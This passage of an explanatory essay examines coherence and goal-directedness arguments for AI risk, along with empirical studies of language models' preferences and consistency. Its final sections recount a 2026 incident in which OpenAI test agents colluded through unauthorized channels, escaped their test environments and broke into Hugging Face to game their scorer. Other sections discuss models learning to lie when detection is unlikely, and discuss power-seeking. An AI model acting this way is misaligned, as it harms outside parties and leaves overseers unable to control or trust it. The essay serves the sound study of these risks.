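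Grace and Shah largely agreed by the end. Grace's summary for AI Impacts, which Shah approved, concludes that there is some pressure toward coherence, and arguably toward goal-directedness, if an agent starts with a minimal amount of goal-directedness. Neither claimed to know how much an agent must start with, or whether the pressure is weak until the agent is already close to a consistent maximizer.

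Even strong pressure toward coherence only makes an agent better at pursuing the preferences it already has. A sales program that pursues profit but refuses to lie has no inconsistency to fix, as long as it ranks the two in a stable way. A commenter under Shah's post made the stronger claim that if an AI is partly goal-directed, that part will tend to remove the rest. Shah thought this seemed right but said a proof would need some assumption about what the rest of the AI is like.

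### Health points

Richard Ngo objected that step 3 is unclear rather than false. He doesn't know what it means for a real agent to maximize expected utility, and he doubts that anyone else does. If we define the agent's utility function by its behavior, Shah's construction applies. Grace wanted to define it partly by internal features, but she then defined a preference as a tendency to produce actions that favor some outcomes across many circumstances, which is again a definition by behavior.

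Ngo draws an analogy to health points in a video game, where a character dies when the number reaches zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points in a class of games, such as that having more is always good. Real people also die if they take enough damage, but that doesn't mean they have health points.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that the concept of health points could still be a great advance. If someone showed that doctors who decide which patients to treat first do best when they act as though each patient had a number of points, and that similar injuries took a similar number from everyone, that would be very useful even if nobody could define "damage" precisely. Ngo agreed that the concept could help doctors choose patients, but not that it could help engineers design an artificial liver. An engineer who aimed for the liver with the most health points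 would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. He thinks people who reason about the design of advanced AI in terms of utility make a similar mistake, because they skip the concepts, instincts and desires that make up goals.

Each is right about a different use. In the gym example, anyone can see the wasted dollar without a theory of preferences and predict that a developer will fix it. The same reasoning doesn't show what goals a trained network will pursue in an untested situation, and the argument for risk depends on that.

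### Theorems for agents that already have goals

Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Shah's post, accepted its central claim but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever argued otherwise. Kosoy read Yudkowsky as claiming that *if* an agent is goal-directed, it must be an expected utility maximizer, so expected utility is the right mathematics for describing it. On this reading, the theorems don't show whether AI systems will have goals. Kosoy added that even the conditional claim establishes little without further constraints on the utility function, and took this as a reason to look for better assumptions than the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

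Kosoy expects AI to have goals because of the work people need it to do. Protecting the world from a dangerous AI would take sophisticated long-term plans, and the ability to make such plans is almost by definition goal-directed behavior.

Shah disagreed, citing Google Maps, which plans routes that people want and then follow, and never tries to gather resources. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works inside a model of the world that somebody gave it. A generally intelligent system, Kosoy argued, has to build its own model, and any model good enough for general intelligence will show that gathering resources is useful for many purposes. Kosoy also saw little safety in having a person carry out the plan, because someone who follows a plan they can't understand is an extension of the machine, and someone who does understand it could let the machine carry it out.

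A system can know that resources are useful without wanting them, as Shah's example of a forecaster with no influence on its own actions showed. But even if a planner wants nothing, its plans can include gathering resources. If asked how to grow as many tomatoes as possible, a powerful planner may propose buying the town's water company first, though it probably wouldn't if asked how to ripen a hundred by Friday. In such cases, the danger comes from the question and from how hard the system searches for an answer.

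Shah and Yudkowsky had much the same disagreement in 2021, over Ngo's suggestion of an AI that states plans without executing them. Yudkowsky saw no significant improvement if the plans were powerful enough to save the world, because people would then be carrying out something just as powerful. Shah thought it would help up to a point, because such plans could cause extinction only if they were so complicated that the people carrying them out didn't realize where they led. He saw a real chance that people could do what was needed with AI whose plans were simpler than that.

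### What customers will pay for

Shah expects goal-directed AI because people build machines to help achieve their goals, and a machine that can pursue a given objective on its own is more useful to them than one that needs constant direction. This is an empirical claim, which evidence could overturn.

The argument needs three premises: that goal-directed systems are more useful than the alternatives, that developers can build them, and that developers will do so despite the risks. Each could be false even if the others are true. For example, a bookkeeper may get all the help she wants from a program that plans for one afternoon and then stops. Developers may also want a system with goals but not know how to make one.

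Shah's confidence in the second premise has changed. When he wrote his posts in 2018, he didn't expect that simply doing more deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from scores for its behavior, would lead to human-level AI. He later thought this more likely, which made him expect powerful systems to be goal-directed, though he still thought it unclear whether such training leads to goals.

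In a 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, Carlsmith defines the systems he worries about by three properties instead of relying on theorems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. Their models represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

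Shah's twitching robot makes no plans, so it falls outside the definition no matter how many utility functions fit its behavior. Google Maps plans routes but does not represent power. A chatbot might describe a coup accurately without ever planning anything. An investigator can check for each property separately, without first deciding what the system's utility function ranges over.

The definition doesn't include wanting power, though. Ana's AI from the earlier example, which refuses to imprison anyone, could have all three properties. Carlsmith argues separately that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, and that it may be hard to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways. The dispute is therefore about which objectives training gives a system that plans.

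### Training that grades results

In the 2021 exchange, Shah summarized Yudkowsky's answer roughly as follows. Developers keep the systems that do impressive things. Shallow rules of thumb can't produce plans that change the world, because such plans fail unless the planner forecasts consequences, notices obstacles and finds ways around them. So selection eventually produces general reasoning about consequences. But it doesn't determine the goal of that reasoning, and surviving and gaining power help achieve most goals.

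Yudkowsky asked Shah not to call this his main argument, since he had tailored it to Ngo's questions. He preferred to say that we should expect catastrophe "by default". Shah agreed emphatically that this kind of reasoning is the frightening part and that developers will build systems that use it. He was more optimistic mainly because he thought the reasoning had a fair chance of ending up aimed at something good enough without much effort, and because he expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest projects. He also expected the rules of thumb to become less shallow gradually, while he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

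In a 2026 comment, Yudkowsky returned to Shah's post and said the objection missed how the original argument worked. He argued that in almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes, a strategy of paying three cents to run in a circle will get a lower grade than one that avoids the payment, so training will remove it. Evolution removes such strategies from animals in the same way. A critic can always say that the AI might have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but training would remove that preference too.

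To see when this works, suppose the fruit-trading robot starts with an apple and ten cents, and training compares a policy that refuses all three trades with one that accepts them.

| What the robot's score depends on | Refuses the trades | Makes the trades | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cents in hand when the market closes | 10 | 7 | Refusing |
| Cents at closing, plus 2 points per trade | 10 | 13 | Circling |
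| 1 point for each move that matches the circling policy | 0 | 3 | Circling |
| Cents at closing, but nobody ever offers these trades | 10 | 10 | Neither |

Yudkowsky is right about the first row and right to dismiss the third, which uses Shah's construction as a training target, since nobody would adopt it by accident. The second row is more realistic, because a company might well reward a sales program for every deal it closes. In the last row, the robot keeps whatever habit it started with, because training can only remove waste that occurs during training. So the argument depends on what developers grade and which situations training includes.

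A reply in line with Byrnes's account of pure consequentialism divided the argument in two. The first part has to show that outcomes are what matter to the agent, and the second that, if they are, a highly competent agent will seek power. On this account, Shah's point was only that nobody can skip the first part, because some strange desires give no reason to seek power however competently an agent satisfies them. One such desire is to avoid all planning and act at random. The reply accepted Yudkowsky's claim about training as a perfectly good way to supply the first part, and noted that developers already train models this way, with rewards for answers that a program can check. But it criticized his earlier writing for tending to assume the first part without argument.

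Some participants wanted the term "coherence arguments" to cover both parts, and others wanted it to cover only the second. The label matters less than the fact that the first part is a prediction about what AI developers will do. According to the reply, that prediction is a very strong default expectation but has no airtight proof, and this gap is valuable because researchers might be able to use it.

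The discussion then turned to an example in which a teacher runs a pretend stock market for teenagers who don't care how much fake money they end with, but would love to see a share price hit 69 or 666. The market will be full of easy profits that nobody bothers to take. One participant answered that these students would soon run out of money, and that anyone who traded sensibly would then set the prices. That is Grace's third route, and it works if at least one student wants the money and the teacher doesn't refill the other students' accounts every morning. AI developers can similarly keep rewarding a model for honesty at the expense of results, in which case training won't remove its honesty for being wasteful.

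Yudkowsky also gave a real case, in which AI systems hacked their way out of confinement and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argued that systems full of arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to do this. The case supports that argument, but it is weaker evidence about whether such systems have goals that outlast a task, since a system with no goal beyond its current task could have done the same.

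### Grabbing resources without wanting them

Training on results can also produce what looks like a drive for resources in a system with no such goal. In the comments on Shah's post, one person doubted that Omohundro's theory explained much, because superhuman chess programs had never tried to shut down other programs on the same computer to free up memory. Another commenter described how a program like AlphaZero, which uses a neural network to guide its search through possible moves, could come to do this.

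1. The search stores more and more positions until the computer runs out of memory.
2. The operating system reacts by shutting down some program to free memory, and it may choose one other than the chess program.
3. The chess program can now store more positions, judges them better and wins more often.
4. Training therefore strengthens the habit of searching very widely early in the game.

The chess program never represents the other programs or the fact that they exist. The commenter noted that in some designs the network couldn't detect the benefit.

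The story is hypothetical, and the first commenter took it as support for his view that a programmer who thought about memory could prevent the problem with a fixed limit, and that no theorem about utility maximizers would have prompted the idea. He has a point about this case. The habit doesn't aim at anything, so it won't find a way around the limit, but a system that planned to get more memory might look for one. The argument for risk therefore depends on planning as well as training on results.

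### Search or imitation

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes begins by observing that nearly everything in the world, such as a dirt clod, is harmless because it can't do anything impressive. An AI might instead found companies and run them for years, or invent new fields of science. Random actions would essentially never achieve that, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones.

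Byrnes claims that only two explanations work in practice. One is consequentialism, in which the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfill them. The other is imitation, in which it learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does the same. He thinks today's large language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and that they aren't ruthless because the people they imitate mostly aren't. But he doesn't believe imitation can go far beyond what people have already worked out. He therefore thinks superintelligence will depend on search, whether language models stay within those limits and another kind of AI overtakes them, or someone modifies them to use the full power of search.

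Byrnes argues that search brings ruthlessness because it turns mild aims into extreme ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a reason to drug the human, if that is the surest way to make them happy, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Suppose a lie earns an AI 3 points and a trainer who catches it takes away 10. If the trainer catches nine lies in ten, lying is worth 3 − 9 = −6 points on average, so training discourages it. If the trainer catches two in ten, lying is worth 3 − 2 = 1 point on average. An AI that can tell the two situations apart will learn to lie in the second. As evidence, Byrnes cites the experience of people who built reinforcement learning agents before language models became dominant, and a 2020 DeepMind blog post about agents that satisfied the letter of their objective in ways nobody intended.

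He grants that humans are an exception, because evolution gave them social instincts. Developers might do something similar for AI, but he says nobody yet knows how.

The weakest premise is that an AI system relies on either imitation or search, but not both. A commenter pointed out that developers are using more and more reinforcement learning on language models, and that the papers Byrnes cites to show that imitation dominates may not stay relevant for long. The result could be a system that plans for consequences while keeping the humanlike aims it learned from its initial training text. Byrnes would call this a mixed consequentialist, and he accepts that such minds can exist.

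The same commenter asked why a model couldn't imitate the process by which people invent things, since people search for what works and most of them aren't ruthless. The reply was that language models can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics), but not how he changes over that month. A model that read the diaries of a thousand students of category theory would learn the subject, along with the students' usual misconceptions, but it wouldn't learn how to learn a subject that is missing from its training data.

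This is a factual claim about what current methods can't do, and better methods could refute it. The commenter thought someone could probably combine a language model, reinforcement learning and some kind of memory into a system that keeps making discoveries, but would likely make it ruthless by accident unless they knew exactly what they were doing or got very lucky.

Byrnes's examples of ruthless search mostly involve systems that started without humanlike aims, so they don't show how quickly training on results erodes such aims. His conclusion depends more on that rate than on where an AI's abilities first came from.

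### Does capability bring coherence?

The pseudonymous AI writer 1a3orn doubts that the drive to build more capable AIs will inevitably make them more coherent, a premise many of these arguments share. People who want to get things done earn money, befriend the powerful and study relevant subjects, while people who want inner coherence take long walks to reflect on what they have really wanted, or try very different things to see whether they like them. These activities are so different that some seem opposed, and people who pursue total coherence can spend their whole lives on it and accomplish little.

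This is more than an analogy for two further reasons. First, an agent with limited computing power has to divide its effort between becoming coherent, which mostly requires knowing and changing itself, and becoming capable, which mostly requires knowing the world. Second, children and language models both learn a great deal from others before they can reflect on any of it. They end up with a tangle of habits, each triggered by particular situations, that neither they nor anyone else can easily inspect.

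One reply was that this standard is too strict, because coherence only means not undermining your own goals, and people who are good at earning money are mostly coherent when they are earning it.

Another argument was that tasks demand coherence, even if minds do not. This extends the argument that a system that finishes long projects must behave as if it wants to finish them, and AI companies are competing to complete longer jobs. 1a3orn found this more plausible, but noted that it applies to a particular run of the system on a particular job, while many worries about AI concern a goal that the model carries from one job to the next. For example, a program could run the same model on two jobs for rival clients, and each run could be perfectly coherent without the two sharing a goal.

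A supporter of the second reply thought that such goals would spread through the mind. On this view, habits that serve long-term aims would come to control the short-sighted ones, which don't involve planning to prevent this. 1a3orn answered that this holds only if the mind's own habits determine how it develops. So far, data and environment have mostly determined that, and they may reward short-term habits or penalize habits that start to control others. That seems right for current systems, because developers decide what a model trains on next, but it would become less so if AI systems took over that decision.

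An AI can also be coherent in one way without being coherent in others. One researcher in the discussion suggested training a model to deny knowing who won the 2024 US election, then seeing how hard it is to get the answer out of it. The researcher guessed it wouldn't be very hard, and saw no reason for smarter models to be much better at hiding the answer. If so, an AI might pursue a project steadily for weeks and still be bad at hiding an aim from people who question it, which would make a long-running plot much harder to carry out.

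1a3orn didn't present this as a case against AI risk in general, and one commenter thought most of the reasons for fear remained. In the commenter's view, powerful AI is frightening because it could be competent at something other than what people want, and extremely effective behavior with no consistent aim might be even more dangerous than a coherent goal that is only slightly wrong. For example, an AI that disabled a power station for one client and repaired it for another the next day would have no single goal, but it would still cause a blackout. It would be much easier to stop, though, than an AI that had already made sure nobody could switch it off.

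## What do current AI systems show about the structure of their goals?

Arguments about training predict what sort of goals AI systems will have, and researchers can check some of those predictions on existing models. They have given models questionnaires and small tasks, repeated the same task many times, and investigated a serious break-in. The argument for risk needs an AI whose utility function has a limited domain, and whose goals are fairly simple, concern outcomes, reach far enough ahead and are large enough in scope. Each study bears on only some of these premises.

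### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as the model receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two descriptions, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only A or B. They repeated each question with the options in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

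They then looked for a utility function that reproduces the counts. To allow for noise, the function gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The predicted probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. If a kayak has an average utility of 1 and a horse 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the kayak 84% of the time.

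Such a function might not have fitted the models' choices, because it has only 1,000 numbers to account for the 124,750 pairs among the 500 outcomes. If a model chose between each pair by a separate coin flip, about a quarter of all triples would be cyclic, with x preferred to y, y to z, and z to x. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples were cyclic. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.

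This is evidence about the domain premise. Shah could fit a utility function to any behavior because he let it range over everything that happens in a run. Mazeika and colleagues let theirs range over 500 fixed descriptions, so most patterns of choice would have ruled out a good fit. But their list mixes outcomes with activities. One item is a rise in US interest rates, and in another the model spends three hours making an infographic about the history of mathematics. A good fit over such a list doesn't show whether a model's preferences are more about how the world turns out or about its own actions.

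Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value things for what they lead to. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings. If a model does this, a start with a 70% chance of the good ending should have a higher utility than one with a 20% chance. Larger models fitted this pattern better, and the fit disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. Larger models also gave gambles utilities closer to the average utility of their possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

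Larger models rank situations more consistently by their consequences. This only partly supports the premise about outcomes, because a model can rank situations without steering toward the ones it ranks highly. Shah's imaginary forecaster, whose knowledge never influences its actions, could pass all of these tests.

The evidence that these goals are simple is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity with a simple linear formula, and the predictions were better for larger models. This suggests that the models represent something like utilities internally. But 500 ratings look more like a person's tastes than like a goal such as "win at chess", and the formula's accuracy doesn't show whether some short rule would reproduce them. Different models' ratings also became more alike as the models became more capable, and the researchers suspect that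 the models learned them from overlapping training text.

### Would a model act on its ratings?

The best evidence that the fitted utilities predict more than A-or-B answers comes from open-ended questions. For example, the researchers asked models which one painting from a particular museum they would save from a fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so 36.6% of the time.

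The model is still only answering questions, and it gives up nothing by choosing to save a painting. The test therefore can't measure how much effort or risk the model would accept to save the painting it rates highest, and the argument for AI risk depends on this.

Models' statements can also conflict. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference if asked outright. They take the choices as evidence of its real values, though the denial is also an output of the model. If GPT-4o had to allocate medicine between two countries, we couldn't tell from the fitted utility function whether it would act in line with its choices, its denial, or some third rule, such as the instructions of the hospital that deployed it.

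Averaging over the order of the options can also hide how much that order affects a model's choices. A model that always picks the first option will pick each outcome half the time across both orders, so the fit makes it look indifferent. In use, though, the model sees only one order, and that order determines its choice. Larger models were more consistent across versions of the same question, so the problem shrinks with scale, but it can still be large in some settings. In the investment questions that Rios-Sialer and colleagues put to a small model, the order of the options mattered more than the deadline.

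The A-or-B format also hides the preferential gaps that Thornley thinks could make an AI safe to shut down, because a model with no preference between an egg and an album still has to name one. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, though they say that decisiveness alone could come from a random arrangement of preferences. When a model splits evenly between two options, Thornley's test of slightly improving one could show whether the model is indifferent or has a gap.

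The study has some bearing on scope and horizon. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity N of some good, such as years of healthy life, the utilities often followed the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b.

On this curve, going from 1 to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. In the earlier gamble on world takeover, an AI with a similar utility function was much more cautious than one with linear utility. Real models may not be as cautious, because a curve fitted to ratings of other people's health needn't describe a model's utility from having resources itself.

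To measure patience, the researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, and larger models' choices generally fitted one better. But the main analysis left out models whose choices gave no consistent curve, so it can't show how common consistent time preferences are.

Mazeika and colleagues also scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI. Models gave moderately higher ratings to outcomes with more peaceful power, regardless of model size. Larger models tended to give strongly negative ratings to power through physical force, although a few capable ones didn't. In a separate test, larger models were more averse to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues say this result doesn't show that today's models resist such changes.

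In a final experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, while the share of open questions on which it gave its highest-utility answer fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. Ordinary training on answers can therefore change these ratings substantially, at least in a small model. The researchers measured only answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training would also change what the model does as an agent.

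### How hard does a model try?

Instead of asking models what they prefer, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, gave them a goal and measured how fully they used their abilities to reach it. Rohin Shah is one of the co-authors. The earlier measures of goal-directedness mostly asked how well a goal explains behavior, which makes a weak but determined agent look aimless. Everitt and colleagues divide by what the agent could have achieved:

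GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

Suppose a robot has three blocks, 6, 8 and 10 centimeters high, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Picking at random gives 16 centimeters on average, and the tallest tower is 18. The robot's measurements are imprecise, so the best it could average is 17.8. If it actually averages 17.2, it gains 1.2 centimeters over random picking out of a possible 1.8, so its score is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A robot with worse eyesight scores 1 if it does as well as its eyesight allows, even if its towers are shorter on average.

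Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of each task separately to find out how well a model's abilities would let it perform. They asked a model only for a block's height and let it measure the block any number of times with a noisy instrument. They then used its errors to simulate how tall a tower it would build if it measured as carefully during the full task. In other tasks, models had to split blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or carry out a building plan while the environment sometimes replaced their moves with random ones and interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia.

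The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per setting. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead and built a poor tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

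The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks. They also ranked in a similar order, except for the Gemini models, on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. This suggests that persistence is a fairly stable trait of a model, which would matter for long projects.

The weak point is the estimate of ability. If a model is equally careless when it measures a single block and when it builds a tower, its estimated ability drops along with its result, and it still gets the maximum score. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less motivation than long ones, and their results are consistent with that assumption but don't prove it. They also had to leave out models that reason at length before answering, because those models often made up the environment's replies.

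A follow-up, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), raises the opposite worry that a model may pursue a goal firmly but fail because it lacks the ability. It therefore combines behavioral tests with *probes*, which try to read goal-related information from a network's internal activity. The agent was robust to changes that kept a task equally hard and to tasks with instrumental goals, but it was sensitive to irrelevant cues that looked like goals. If a robot looking for a key walks over to a similar-looking object, it is still searching for something, but its goal is easier to redirect than that of the planner in the standard argument for risk.

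These experiments test goals given in the instructions, so they show how competently a model pursues an assigned outcome, but not what other goals it has. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly. Gemini 1.5 Pro may have stopped measuring because it was careless or because it was weighing accuracy against brevity, and its score would be the same either way.

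A high goal-directedness score isn't always desirable, either. An agent told to make money that refuses to commit fraud, even when fraud would make more, isn't using all its abilities toward the goal. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider excessive goal-directedness dangerous and say many ethical principles require agents to be only partially goal-directed.

### Failures that go away on a second try

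Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. If AI systems had strong goals of their own, they would presumably err in a consistent direction. Hägele and colleagues ran each model many times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the target, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a programming task has two automatic tests, and a model's program should pass both.

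| How the model does | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes the first test, never the second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes each test 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Passes each test 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Passes each test 99% of the time | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

For pass-or-fail tests, error-incoherence is the probability that a model passes when we pick one of its failures at random and run the model on that test again.

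The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questionnaires about AI risk, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The clearest result was that the share of error that came from variance (error-incoherence) grew as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models often reason longer because a question is hard, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median still had much higher error-incoherence than the others, although they were about as accurate.

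Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned to move toward the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

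Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, this bears on the premises about outcomes and horizon. An agent that makes a mistake on 2% of its steps has a 64% chance of making at least one in 50 steps, so a long plan needs a way to notice and repair mistakes. In one experiment, averaging many answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. An agent usually can't do this with actions, because it can't undo most of them and try again.

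### Does inconsistency make an AI safer?

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of the paper and its accompanying blog post, objects first to the word "incoherence". In the table, the model that almost never fails is the most incoherent. The critique gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which is nearly perfect but very incoherent by this measure. A rock, which always does the same thing, would be perfectly coherent. The measure describes only how a system's errors divide between bias and variance, not how large they are, so a system that wins almost every contest with people could still score as highly incoherent.

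The critic also argues that in most of the experiments consistency stayed the same or rose with model size. In another model family, Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell as models grew on four of five groups of questions. A small imitation optimizer that misses the lowest point lacks the ability to find it, which is different from having another goal. The critic accepts that the paper could fairly have reported that error-incoherence increases with task length.

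In a reply, the paper's side conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence, and that "coherence" was a confusing word for consistency between runs. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models being tested. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the result about length but finds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, which have different causes and remedies.

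The reply's most useful point for the risk argument is that an AI can be consistent within a run without being consistent between runs. Suppose an AI runs a simulated company 100 times, and each time it steadily pursues a different project that nobody asked for. Its errors have high variance, but any single run could still be a disaster. So the study is evidence against one hidden goal that a model carries from run to run, but it provides little evidence about how competently the model pursues whatever goal it has in a given run.

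A commenter on the first critique drew a related distinction using companies. Google probably has more parts working at cross-purposes than when it had ten employees, but it is far more capable. The commenter suggested the term *relative coherence* for how well the parts work together compared with how well they could, and *absolute coherence* for the ability to put many things together. A company's rivals have more to fear from its absolute coherence.

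Hägele and colleagues acknowledge an important limit. Their tasks had clear targets, so they believe the training objectives matched what people wanted. Where the objective is wrong, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, because a capable model will reliably do the wrong thing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks, many of the agents acted together to get onto the internet and enter other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, communicating through unauthorized channels. According to OpenAI, the main actor was an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its leading models at the time, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs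 that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Yudkowsky cited the incident as evidence that such agents aren't a bundle of arbitrary preferences.

The most detailed account of the agents' motives is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

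OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined. The attackers were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, but most of the rest presumably never had the choice to join.

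Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. In August, METR found a slightly different motive. Many agents had mistakenly been given tasks that nobody could complete, and they were already confident of this, so correct solutions were of little use to them. They wanted a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

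The agents had also misjudged the scorer. They had found a way to produce the data that counted as proof of success, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject the data if they had obtained it in the wrong way. They spent a good part of their effort getting around this check, though METR understands that OpenAI had not set it up, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

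### Is a small goal enough?

Each agent had a bounded task that would end within days. If such a goal can lead an AI to break into another company, the argument for risk requires weaker assumptions than many critics have supposed, at least for the step from having a goal to seeking access.

An agent that can't achieve its task by permitted means gains nothing by obeying, like the AI in the takeover gamble that had nothing to lose. Even a modest goal can therefore lead it to look for forbidden means. In Carlsmith's terms, its satisfaction with the alternative is zero, so only inhibition or a dislike of trying forbidden means and failing could stop it.

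Inhibition didn't stop most of the agents. METR reports that agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined anyway. They had some representation of a conduct rule, but it didn't outweigh their wish to help with the cheating. At least one agent declined after concluding that the activity was malicious. Larger models' answers to Mazeika and colleagues about coercive power would have been a poor guide to this behavior, although those models were older and the question concerned physical force.

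It is harder to say that the agents had only a bounded goal. Some risked ruining their own tasks to get information for the group, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do. Other agents recruited them, looking for ones that had little budget left or thought their transcripts already gave them away. These agents had almost nothing to lose, but helping would not raise their own scores either. METR mentions a general inclination to help "peers". Some agents also arranged for information to reach the others after their own runs had ended, when it could no longer help the senders.

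This resembles the crate robots that care about their combined points. The agents' conduct fits well with Shah's prediction that training on short episodes teaches models to grab short-term reward, but that short-term aim was enough to bring hundreds of them together in an attack that lasted several days.

The incident also shows what error-incoherence leaves out. If we count joining the attack as the error and treat the 533 agents as repeated runs of one situation, fewer than one in ten would have done otherwise, so the error-incoherence is below 0.1. This estimate is rough because the agents influenced one another. Still, the group kept the same aim even though individual agents duplicated work, quarreled and crashed their own machines. Hägele and colleagues set aside this case, in which the system works toward the wrong target.

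METR's account has limits that affect these conclusions. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and they couldn't question the main model. They also let OpenAI remove non-public information, though they say that nothing it removed without explanation was important to their own conclusions. Their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR reports that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. Training might have rewarded this, but METR couldn't confirm it.

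The evidence on scope is mixed too. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents wanted control over people, or access to Hugging Face for its own sake. Their interest in the company dropped sharply on July 12, partly because the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer. An AI that valued access in general would have had reason to keep its access. But many of the agents' runs, including those of the attack's central coordinators, had also ended by that morning. OpenAI also reports that agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure after July 13, the end of the period METR examined.
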